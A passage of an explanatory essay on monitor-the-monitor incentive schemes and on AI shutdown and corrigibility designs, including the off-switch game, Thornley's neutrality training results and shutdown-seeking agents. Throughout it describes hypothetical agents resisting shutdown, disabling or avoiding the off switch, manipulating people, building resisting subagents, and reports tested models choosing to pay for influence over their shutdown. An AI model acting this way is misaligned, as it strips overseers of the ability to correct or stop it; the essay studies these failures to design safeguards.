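Auctioneers and miners apply the rules to everyone else, so somebody may need to check them. Hurwicz describes guards who watch each other in a circle. He also describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own supervisors. Higher judicial officials ended this with a sting operation. The arrests advanced these officials' careers and protected them from blame, so they did not need to be unusually honest to act.

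*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) turns a sting into a contract. An earlier version (Rahman, 2010) begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who pays Bob to check every night that the cash in the till matches the bills. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob will report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he says, he still has no reason to count. In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. She pays Bob on those nights only if he reports a mismatch, and on the other nights only if he doesn't.

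Suppose the wage is 10, counting costs Bob 1 in effort, and Ann takes money one night in five. If Bob counts, he gets 10 − 1 = 9. If he always reports that the till matches, he gets 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, so he does better to count. If Ann took money only one night in twenty, he would average 9.5 by always reporting a match, and she would have to raise the wage above 20 to make counting worthwhile.

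The same method works when the monitor has to check a person. In another example, a firm's owner employs Friday to work and Robinson to check on him. If Friday always worked, Robinson could report this without looking, and Friday would then have no reason to work. The owner therefore secretly tells Friday to shirk some of the time, say 10%. Robinson gets:

- 10 for reporting that Friday shirked, if the owner had told Friday to shirk;
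- 1.11 for reporting that Friday worked, if the owner had told Friday to work;
- nothing for any other report.

If Robinson guesses, he gets 1 on average, whichever answer he gives. If he checks, he gets 2 on average but spends effort worth 1. The two options are equally good, so slightly higher pay makes checking the better one. The owner pays Friday only when Friday was told to work and Robinson, after being told to check, reports that Friday worked.

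The regress ends here because the owner already knows the right answer and so needs no second monitor to judge Robinson's report. Employers use similar tests. Rahman mentions airport security staff who see images of bombs superimposed on their screens, and police departments that dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers would hand them in.

Rahman also proved a more general result. Suppose a monitor departs from instructions in a way that nobody could detect from the results. The monitor's reports must then be just as informative about the workers as before, so the owner can make the departure the new instruction. The monitor might depart from that instruction too, and the owner can repeat the step. If everyone has a finite number of choices, this process must reach an instruction from which any profitable departure by the monitor is detectable.

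### Assumptions behind the contract

The owner has to commit to the contract in advance. If the owner tells Friday to shirk and Robinson correctly reports that he did, the owner owes Robinson 10 and would save money by denying the instruction. Rahman assumes that the instructions can be verified when the owner pays, though he also gives a version in which the owner asks Friday whether he worked.

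Testing Robinson also loses output, because Friday produces nothing when he shirks. The owner can test less often, but then the reward for passing has to rise. If the owner tests 1% of the time, Robinson would need 100 for correctly reporting that Friday shirked. The owner can get as close as they like to a firm where Friday always works, but only if there is no limit on what they can pay. Rahman suggests that the owner could avoid the lost work by testing Robinson with something harmless, such as asking Friday to change the colour of his socks.

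Collusion is a more serious problem. If Friday reveals his instructions to Robinson, Robinson can give the right answer without checking, and Friday can collect his pay without working. Rahman acknowledges this but points out that neither has to share or believe such information. The contract therefore has an honest outcome but doesn't rule out a dishonest one.

In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) makes this objection to both solutions. The guards in Hurwicz's circle indirectly control their own monitors, which makes collusion easier, and Rahman's contract is vulnerable to corruption between the owner and the worker. Strulovici then considers a chain in which each monitor investigates whether the previous one made a false accusation, and any two neighbours can make a deal.

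A monitor who discovers a false accusation could accept a bribe to hide it. The monitor who made the accusation would pay up to the amount of the fine, so the reward for exposing it has to be at least as large as that fine. But a large reward also tempts monitors to accuse people without investigating, which calls for a larger fine at the next level. Suppose monitors catch half of all false accusations. A reward of 10 then requires a fine of at least 20, which requires a reward of at least 20 at the next level. The reward at least doubles with each level, and ten levels up it is more than 10,000.

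Strulovici proved that if rewards have any upper limit, nobody in such a chain investigates and reports honestly. The proof assumes that investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing and that no monitor has scruples. Hurwicz's honest officials, whom he calls "intervenors", would violate the second assumption.

A worker can threaten a monitor instead of bribing one. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies an employer who relies on a monitor's reports to decide when to act. If the employer acts only after a report, the worker can tell that the monitor reported them and can retaliate. Occasionally acting without a report would weaken this threat, but it would also waste effort and sometimes punish innocent people.

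### When new actions become possible

Most of these proofs cover only a fixed set of actions. For example, the VCG auction is safe when each person bids under one name, but not when people can invent more. An auction house or government could restore the proof by checking every bidder's identity, though this would take money and reduce privacy. Yokoo and colleagues also assume that nobody can impersonate another real bidder, so identity theft would bring the problem back. Akbarpour and Li acknowledge that their model leaves out an auctioneer who hires pickpockets or sells counterfeit copies of the item to several winners. Holtman's proof assumes that nothing in the world reacts to which reward function the agent holds, and the causal analysis of reward tampering assumes that the diagram has no missing arrows.

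The theorem about potential-based bonuses is less fragile, because it holds for any set of actions. If the agent in the loop discovers a shortcut from A to C, its bonuses for the round trip still cancel out. The agent can gain from the bonuses only if it can change the potentials. Suppose it travels from A to C, collects a bonus of 16.2, and then persuades the designers to reset C's potential to zero. It can then return to A and keep the full bonus.

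The impossibility theorems also hold when participants have more options. If users and miners can already defeat every useful fee system with private deals, new ways to cheat can't make a system safe. A designer has to limit what participants can do or accept a weaker guarantee, such as an auction that sometimes gives an item to someone who values it less.

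## Agent designs meant to remove the incentive to resist

Nobody can list everything a capable AI system might do to avoid shutdown, so designers can't limit its actions the way an auction house limits its bidders'. Some researchers have therefore tried to design agents that have no incentive to avoid shutdown.

### Uncertainty about the objective

Like the direct learner in the work on reward tampering, an agent can treat a shutdown order as information about what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is trying to do what the human values, but it is unsure how much its planned action is worth to them. Call this value U. The robot can:

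- act immediately, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the human knows U and chooses correctly, allowing the action when U is positive and switching the robot off when U is negative. Deferring is then worth U in the first case and 0 in the second. If the robot acts immediately, it gets U even when U is negative, and if it switches itself off, it gets 0 even when U is positive. Deferring is therefore never worse than either alternative, since E[max(U, 0)] is at least as large as both E[U] and 0, and it is better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

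Suppose U has a 60% chance of being 10 and a 40% chance of being −10. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, while deferring is worth 6. The robot gains nothing by provoking a shutdown, because the human's choice helps only when it reflects what the human wants. If the human decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth only 1, and the robot would act without asking.

Real people fall somewhere between these extremes. The table adds a human who makes the wrong choice 10% of the time.

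| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting immediately | Deferring to a human who never errs | Deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

In this example, the robot defers only if the human is less likely to make a mistake than the action is to be harmful. The incentive to defer therefore weakens as the robot becomes more confident that the action is harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. Their analysis assumes that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

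### When the agent has the wrong doubts

An agent that is uncertain about human preferences can still ignore correction if it is confident in a mistaken belief. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an agent a choice between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely sets of preferences the human has. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, and the agent believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. The agent has no doubt about these values, and both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human says.

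A faulty agent meets a human who will lose 50 in 5% of cases. That is an average loss of 2.5, more than the human can gain in all the other cases. Carey then tries several patches.

| Patch | What the faulty agent does | Can the human come out ahead on average? |
|---|---|---|
| A shutdown order that the agent may ignore | Ignores it | No |
| Code that forces the agent to obey the order | Shuts down | Yes, by 0.9 |
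| The same code, but the agent can avoid places where it would receive the order | Avoids them | No |
| A large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does an agent without the fault | No |
| A payment equal to what the agent expects from carrying on | Avoids the order if doing so earns it even a little | Only if avoiding the order costs something |

The forced obedience in the second row creates a loophole because it gives the agent a reason to avoid receiving the order, which it wouldn't have if it could ignore the order. The last row is a simple form of utility indifference, and it fails in the same way as Holtman's factory agent, which disabled its button when doing so slightly increased production.

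Carey argues that a shutdown button is for cases where every other safeguard has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the agent having correct beliefs. To be safe without that dependence, an agent would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far too much to compute. Under one proposed remedy, the agent follows orders for a fixed period, then checks whether its model of the human predicts them. Carey replies that an agent protected against some kinds of error will still resist correction for others.

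*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds two objections that do not depend on a programming error. First, the agent may not value learning. The derivation above assumes that the agent maximises expected value and expects to make good use of what it learns, but agents that choose in other ways may prefer not to learn. Second, even an agent that values learning may not be certain that it will learn what people prefer. This matters because, as the last column of the table shows, an agent that is 95% confident should ignore a human who errs 10% of the time. If that confidence is misplaced, the agent will ignore people just when they need to stop it.

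### Thornley's theorems

Another approach leaves the agent's goals alone but changes how it compares longer and shorter lives. It comes from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who asked which agents will try to control their shutdown buttons. The theorems in *Corrigibility* concern agents that maximise particular utility functions. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three that apply more widely. Roughly, they are:

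- **First Theorem:** an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers a press will try to cause one.
- **Second Theorem:** an agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- **Third Theorem:** a patient agent will pay costs now to prevent or cause a press later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

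The First Theorem is about an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make a press more likely. If the agent prefers what happens without a press, making a press less likely gives it a better chance of that outcome. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are consistent and that it does not mind interfering with the button as such.

An agent that makes money illustrates the reasoning behind the Second Theorem. It prefers a long life in which it earns $2 to a long life in which it earns $1. If it is exactly indifferent between the $1 life and some shorter life, it must prefer the $2 life to the shorter one, so it has a reason to avoid early shutdown. However the designers adjust the values, the agent can be indifferent between the short life and at most one of the long ones.

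This argument assumes that an agent with no preference between two options is indifferent, so that any small improvement to one would make the agent prefer it. But someone torn between becoming a nurse and a carpenter may still be torn if the nursing job pays an extra $10 a year. Thornley calls a lack of preference that survives such a small improvement a preferential gap.

Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between lives of different lengths. Such an agent can prefer a long life earning $2 to an equally long life earning $1, but has no preference between either of them and any shorter life. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens up to the agent's shutdown. Together with some other conditions, POST implies "Neutrality", which means roughly that the agent never gives anything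 up to change how likely it is to be shut down at one time instead of another.

Suppose an agent is writing a legal summary. Its work will score 3 if it is shut down early, which has a 65% chance of happening, and 9 if it is shut down late, which has a 35% chance. It can spend time on a script that lowers the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but its work will then score only 1 if shutdown is early or 7 if it is late.

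| | Score if shutdown is early | Score if shutdown is late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Write the script | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score writes the script. A neutral agent compares the scores within each column, finds that the script lowers both, and does not change the chances.

Comparing outcomes within each column still seems to let an agent manage the news, as in the earlier coin-and-arm example. Suppose an agent's work will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, but there is a 10% chance that people will shut the agent down early, making the work worthless. The agent can install an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. This lowers the expected value of the work from 6.3 to 4.5. But when the agent runs to the end, the arm raises the average value from 7 to 10, and when it is shut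 down, the work is worth nothing with or without the arm. By the definition of Neutrality, the agent should therefore install the arm. An agent that maximised the expected value of its work would not, so this would be a second-order loophole.

### Training agents to be neutral

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to satisfy POST in small gridworlds. The agent collects coins until time runs out, but it can press a button to get more time. In one gridworld, it can reach a coin worth 2 without pressing the button, or press it and reach a coin worth 4.

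During training, the agent plays the same gridworld 32 times in a row and can't remember what it did before. The reward for each coin is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the value of the coin, and m is the most the agent could collect in a life of the length it chose. Dividing by m makes the best short life and the best long life equally rewarding. The current round is number i, there are k possible lengths, and the agent has already chosen this length a times. The constant λ is 0.9. If there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in the first two rounds, the multiplier in the third round is 0.9 for another long life and about 1.11 for a short one. An agent with a memory could alternate between the two lengths, but the best policy for an agent without a memory is to choose each length at random half the time and collect as much as it can in the time it has.

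Cullen and colleagues measure two things:

- **Neutrality score:** the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, it runs from 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one to 1 for an even split. An 80–20 split scores 0.72.
- **Usefulness score:** the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, counting only coins it could reach in a life of the length it chose.

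The tests used 200 gridworlds that the agents had not seen. With two common learning algorithms, agents trained on ordinary rewards scored 0 for neutrality and 0.67 and 0.64 for usefulness. Agents trained on the new reward scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness with both algorithms. The agents with ordinary rewards were more useful in the training gridworlds, so the researchers suspect that choosing at random stops agents from relying too heavily on the details of those gridworlds.

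The researchers also trained language models by asking them to choose a shutdown time and a quality of work. They later found that some of their first results partly reflected the order of the options. *Towards shutdownable agents*, an online summary updated in October 2026, reports new experiments on four models, with the options in random order. The models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on neutrality and at least 0.99 on usefulness.

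In a harder test, the researchers checked whether models trained on these simple choices would also refuse to pay for influence over their shutdown. They gave the models 500 choices like the one about the legal summary and 300 more in which the gain in expected score was small. The table shows how often the models paid.

| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, new training | Small gains, ordinary training | Small gains, new training |
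|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

A neutral agent would never pay, so the training made these models only partly neutral. The improvement probably isn't just the result of more random choices, since randomness would push the figures towards 50%, and two of them fell below that. The models also still mostly chose sensibly in other tests. For example, they rarely paid for an earlier shutdown. But all of the tests used multiple-choice questions about hypothetical tasks, and none of the models had to act on its answer.

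POST is meant to be a safeguard in case the agent learns the wrong goals. This works only if POST is easier to train reliably than good goals are. Thornley expects it to be, because the length of an agent's life is easy to observe and the condition is simple. The researchers have not yet tested this.

In a discussion of the results, someone asked whether a neutral agent might build subagents that resist shutdown. The respondent conceded that POST alone doesn't rule this out, since subagents could help the agent however long it runs, but added that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral and that training a different kind of agent would be hard. A neutral agent also wouldn't spend resources hiding what it was doing to avoid an early shutdown, so people would probably notice. This is reassuring when hiding takes resources, but much less so when the subagents happen to be inconspicuous.

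### Requests, and the cost of neutrality

Thorstad objects to the First Theorem's assumption that an agent does not mind interfering with its button. The theorem leaves out the human's request. A dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but may still drop it when told to. Likewise, an agent might generally want to carry on but want to stop once somebody asks. It could take the request as a sign that carrying on would do harm, as in the off-switch game, or it could care about respecting people's wishes.

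Thornley had argued that it would be difficult to train a reliable aversion to manipulating the button. Thorstad responds that the agent would need this aversion only if it were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, which nobody has shown.

This weakens the theorem as evidence that future agents will resist shutdown. But Thornley also uses the theorems as a guide to design, because an agent that reliably leaves its shutdown button alone must violate at least one of their conditions. Thorstad's obedient agent violates one, but its developers would have to find out whether they had built such an agent. They would also have to make sure it cared about more than obeying requests, since an agent that dislikes disobeying can avoid disobeying by stopping people from making requests.

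Thorstad's other objection is that neutral agents perform badly. Suppose a short life earns 2 coins and a long one earns 100. An agent that maximises its coins always takes the long life. A neutral agent chooses at random and averages 51, yet it gets the maximum usefulness score of 1. The loss has no limit, because the agent still chooses at random however many coins the long life offers. Thorstad compares this to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying tax whether or not they go to jail, and ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

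Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Thornley answers that agents should choose lengths at random only when they know exactly how long each option will last. In the real world, almost any option leaves some chance of shutdown at any time, so neutrality applies. Thornley argues that neutral agents can pursue goals well, and the researchers plan to test this.

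The answer deals with the random choices, but neutrality still makes the agent less useful. A neutral agent would refuse to do slightly worse work even if that raised its chance of finishing a valuable job from 10% to 90%. Designers can't fix this without also giving the agent a reason to resist shutdown, because its refusal to give anything up for more time is what keeps it from resisting.

### A goal of being shut down

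When a fixed payoff for shutdown is too high, an agent tries to bring about its own shutdown. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes deliberately building an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. Its designers make shutdown hard for the agent to achieve directly but agree to shut it down once it has done useful work, which gives it a reason to do that work.

They see three advantages:

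- Shutdown is much easier to define and reward than something like human flourishing.
- An agent that has shut down cannot go on protecting its success. By contrast, an agent told to make a thousand paperclips might keep counting them, or make a million to be sure.
- If the agent becomes able to escape human control, it should use that ability to shut itself down.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier theoretical design for an agent that would shut down immediately if it could. Such an agent is safe partly because it may do very little. One way to produce it is to make all its rewards negative, so that every moment of running lowers its total reward.

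Soares and colleagues raised the main objection, that the agent will manipulate people into shutting it down. In Goldstein and Robinson's example, an agent that is supposed to draw cute animals draws disturbing pictures to get itself shut down. It would gain nothing from the pictures without the shutdown goal, so this is a second-order loophole.

Goldstein and Robinson reply that the agent fails safely. People switch it off, adjust the next version so that misbehaving is a slower way to reach its goal of being shut down, and try again. For example, they could cut a misbehaving agent's computing power until it can do no more harm, but delay full shutdown. They also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only while developing a system, and giving the final version a different goal. But this removes the protection when people start to rely on the system.

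Their reply is to patch each failure as it appears, which relies on every failure being harmless. That is reasonable when the failure is a disturbing picture, but not when the agent's first successful way of alarming people does serious damage. The agent may also learn to value pressing the button instead of shutting down, and disable the button so it can keep pressing. It may also resist being given a different goal, since losing the shutdown goal would make shutdown less likely. Goldstein and Robinson accept that their agent might not be corrigible in this sense.

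### Conditions on how the agent shuts down

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, examines a version in which shutdown is the agent's first goal and useful work its second. An agent that finds shutdown out of reach turns to the work. Conitzer lists several ways this could go wrong. The agent might:

- do enormous harm in the course of shutting itself down;
- create other AI systems first, to make sure that it stays off;
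- put off shutting down while it rearranges the world to improve its chances;
- spend all its time looking for a way to shut down and never do the work.

Conitzer therefore adds that the agent should shut down quickly and "gracefully", with little effect on anything else, and in the way its designers intended. An agent whose only goal is to press the button may find a way to press it and keep running, and one whose only goal is to be off may find a destructive way to achieve that. Conitzer suggests giving the agent the goal of pressing the button and thereby shutting down.

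These conditions partly restart the regress, because each one blocks a loophole that the shutdown goal created, and some need further definition. Requiring the agent to have little effect on the world brings back the problems of side-effect penalties, including the choice of baseline and the use of subagents. Conitzer also considers an agent that helps other AI systems shut down because its own choice is evidence that they will help it in return. The suggested remedy is another patch, specifying that the agent must shut down without help from other AI systems.

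The cycle of patching loopholes and finding new ones could end with an agent that aims to shut down. A tax adviser who finds one loophole looks for another, but this agent stops searching once it finds an acceptable way to shut down. Designers don't have to block every harmful route to shutdown if a harmless one is always easier and the agent prefers it.

Conitzer sketches a proof of this that rests on four assumptions. First, for every dangerous level of ability, there is a lower level at which an agent can already shut itself down. Second, developers test an agent between these two levels before building anything stronger. Third, that agent shuts itself down at once. Fourth, the developers then stop building stronger agents. If all four hold, nobody ever builds a dangerous agent. The conclusion follows easily, but Conitzer says the assumptions are strong. The fourth is about people, who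 may respond to a shutdown by making the next one harder, especially if they have come to depend on the system.

### Ranked objectives

A designer can also keep the useful goal and place other objectives above it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes five, in order of priority:

1. deferring to humans;
2. keeping the off switch accessible;
3. telling the truth;
4. having little effect on the world;
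5. doing the task.

The agent adds up its scores on all five objectives, but the weights are far enough apart that a gain on a lower one is not supposed to make up for a loss on a higher one. This depends on the limit on the task reward. A large enough bribe overcame the penalty of 10,000 on Holtman's factory agent, but no bribe would have if the agent's reward from cars had been capped at 9,000.

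Even so, large weights alone do not stop an agent from gambling. A 50% chance of triggering the 10,000 penalty lowers the expected score by only 5,000, so the agent would still take that chance for a reward of 9,000. Ranking obedience strictly above the task, so that the task only breaks ties between equally obedient plans, would prevent this. But an agent can nearly always do something to make its obedience slightly more certain, so it might never start the task.

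One theorem in the proposal guarantees that the agent is corrigible in a single round of an off-switch game where neither side sees everything. A second theorem covers agents that act over long periods and create other agents. It limits the probability that such an agent breaks any of the safety requirements, provided that the agent has learned each objective with only a small error and plans nearly as well as possible. Learning the objectives accurately is the main problem left, according to the proposal. The second theorem would not cover Carey's agent with the reversed sign, because the error in that agent's learned objective was not small.

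How a designer scores deference also matters. Rewarding the agent for each shutdown order it obeys would give it a reason to provoke orders. Penalizing it for each order it disobeys would avoid this problem.

### Absolute duties

An absolutist agent follows certain rules no matter what it could gain by breaking them. One such rule could be never to interfere with its off switch. This rule would apply only to the agent's own actions, so the agent would not devote vast resources to guarding the switch against remote dangers. Nor would it break the rule once to prevent two other agents from breaking it.

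Almost any action has some tiny chance of interfering with the switch, so an agent that refused to take any chance could do almost nothing. Suppose the rule instead allows each action that has less than a 1% chance of interference. The agent could then take 100 actions, each with an independent 0.9% chance, and the chance of interfering at least once would be about 60%. Designers could apply the limit to the agent's whole plan, but a long and useful plan might then break the rule because small, unavoidable risks add up.

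The guarantee also covers only acts that the agent recognises as forbidden. An agent forbidden to disable the switch may get a subagent to do it, and a rule against this would need a definition of a subagent. An absolute rule that stops the agent from trading safety for reward therefore still lets it search for the nearest unblocked strategy.

### Limited optimisation

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser, proposed in 2016, weakens the agent's search for the highest-scoring action. The designers start with a source of fairly safe actions, such as the plans people would normally suggest. The agent ranks these actions by their score on its objective, then picks at random from the top fraction, q, instead of taking the best.

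Suppose 1,000 equally likely plans include one that would disable the off switch, and this plan has the highest score. A maximiser will certainly choose it. A quantiliser with q set to 10% picks at random from the best 100, so it has a 1% chance of choosing that plan.

A quantiliser is never more than 1/q times as likely as the original source to choose any particular plan, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of picking a plan at random from the source. This has a major advantage over a list of penalties, because the designers don't need to know which plans are harmful. They do need to know that the source rarely produces harmful plans, and the agent must not be able to influence the source.

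The protection also weakens with repeated use. An agent that makes 100 independent choices, each with a 1% chance of disaster, has a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster. A larger q makes the agent safer but less effective, and at 100% it imitates the source. With any q, it is unlikely to choose a plan much better than the ones people usually think of.

### What each design gives up

| Design | What its guarantee assumes | What designers give up |
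|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the objective | The agent has the right range of doubts, and people rarely make mistakes | Obedience once the agent is confident enough |
| No preference between lives of different length | Training produces these preferences in new situations | The agent's willingness to pay for more time, however valuable |
| A goal of being shut down | A harmless way to shut down is always the easiest | A dependable worker, and easy changes to its goal |
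| Ranked objectives | The agent has learned every objective accurately | Useful work that conflicts with a higher objective |
| Absolute duties | The agent recognises every forbidden act | Useful work that carries a small risk |
| Quantilisers | The source of actions is safe, and the agent makes few choices | Plans much better than those in the source |

Making the agent uncertain about its objective reduces performance the least, because an agent with accurate beliefs defers only when deferring is expected to help. But this design doesn't keep the agent obedient when it is confidently wrong, which is the case a shutdown button is meant for. The other designs are meant to keep that protection by making the agent less useful, and some developers may not accept the loss of usefulness if their competitors avoid it.

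Developers could combine some of these designs. A quantiliser could choose among the plans that a set of absolute duties allows, and Conitzer suggests adding the shutdown goal to an agent that already has other safeguards. Other combinations are impossible. For example, an agent that wants to be shut down prefers that to happen sooner, so it cannot also be neutral about when it happens.
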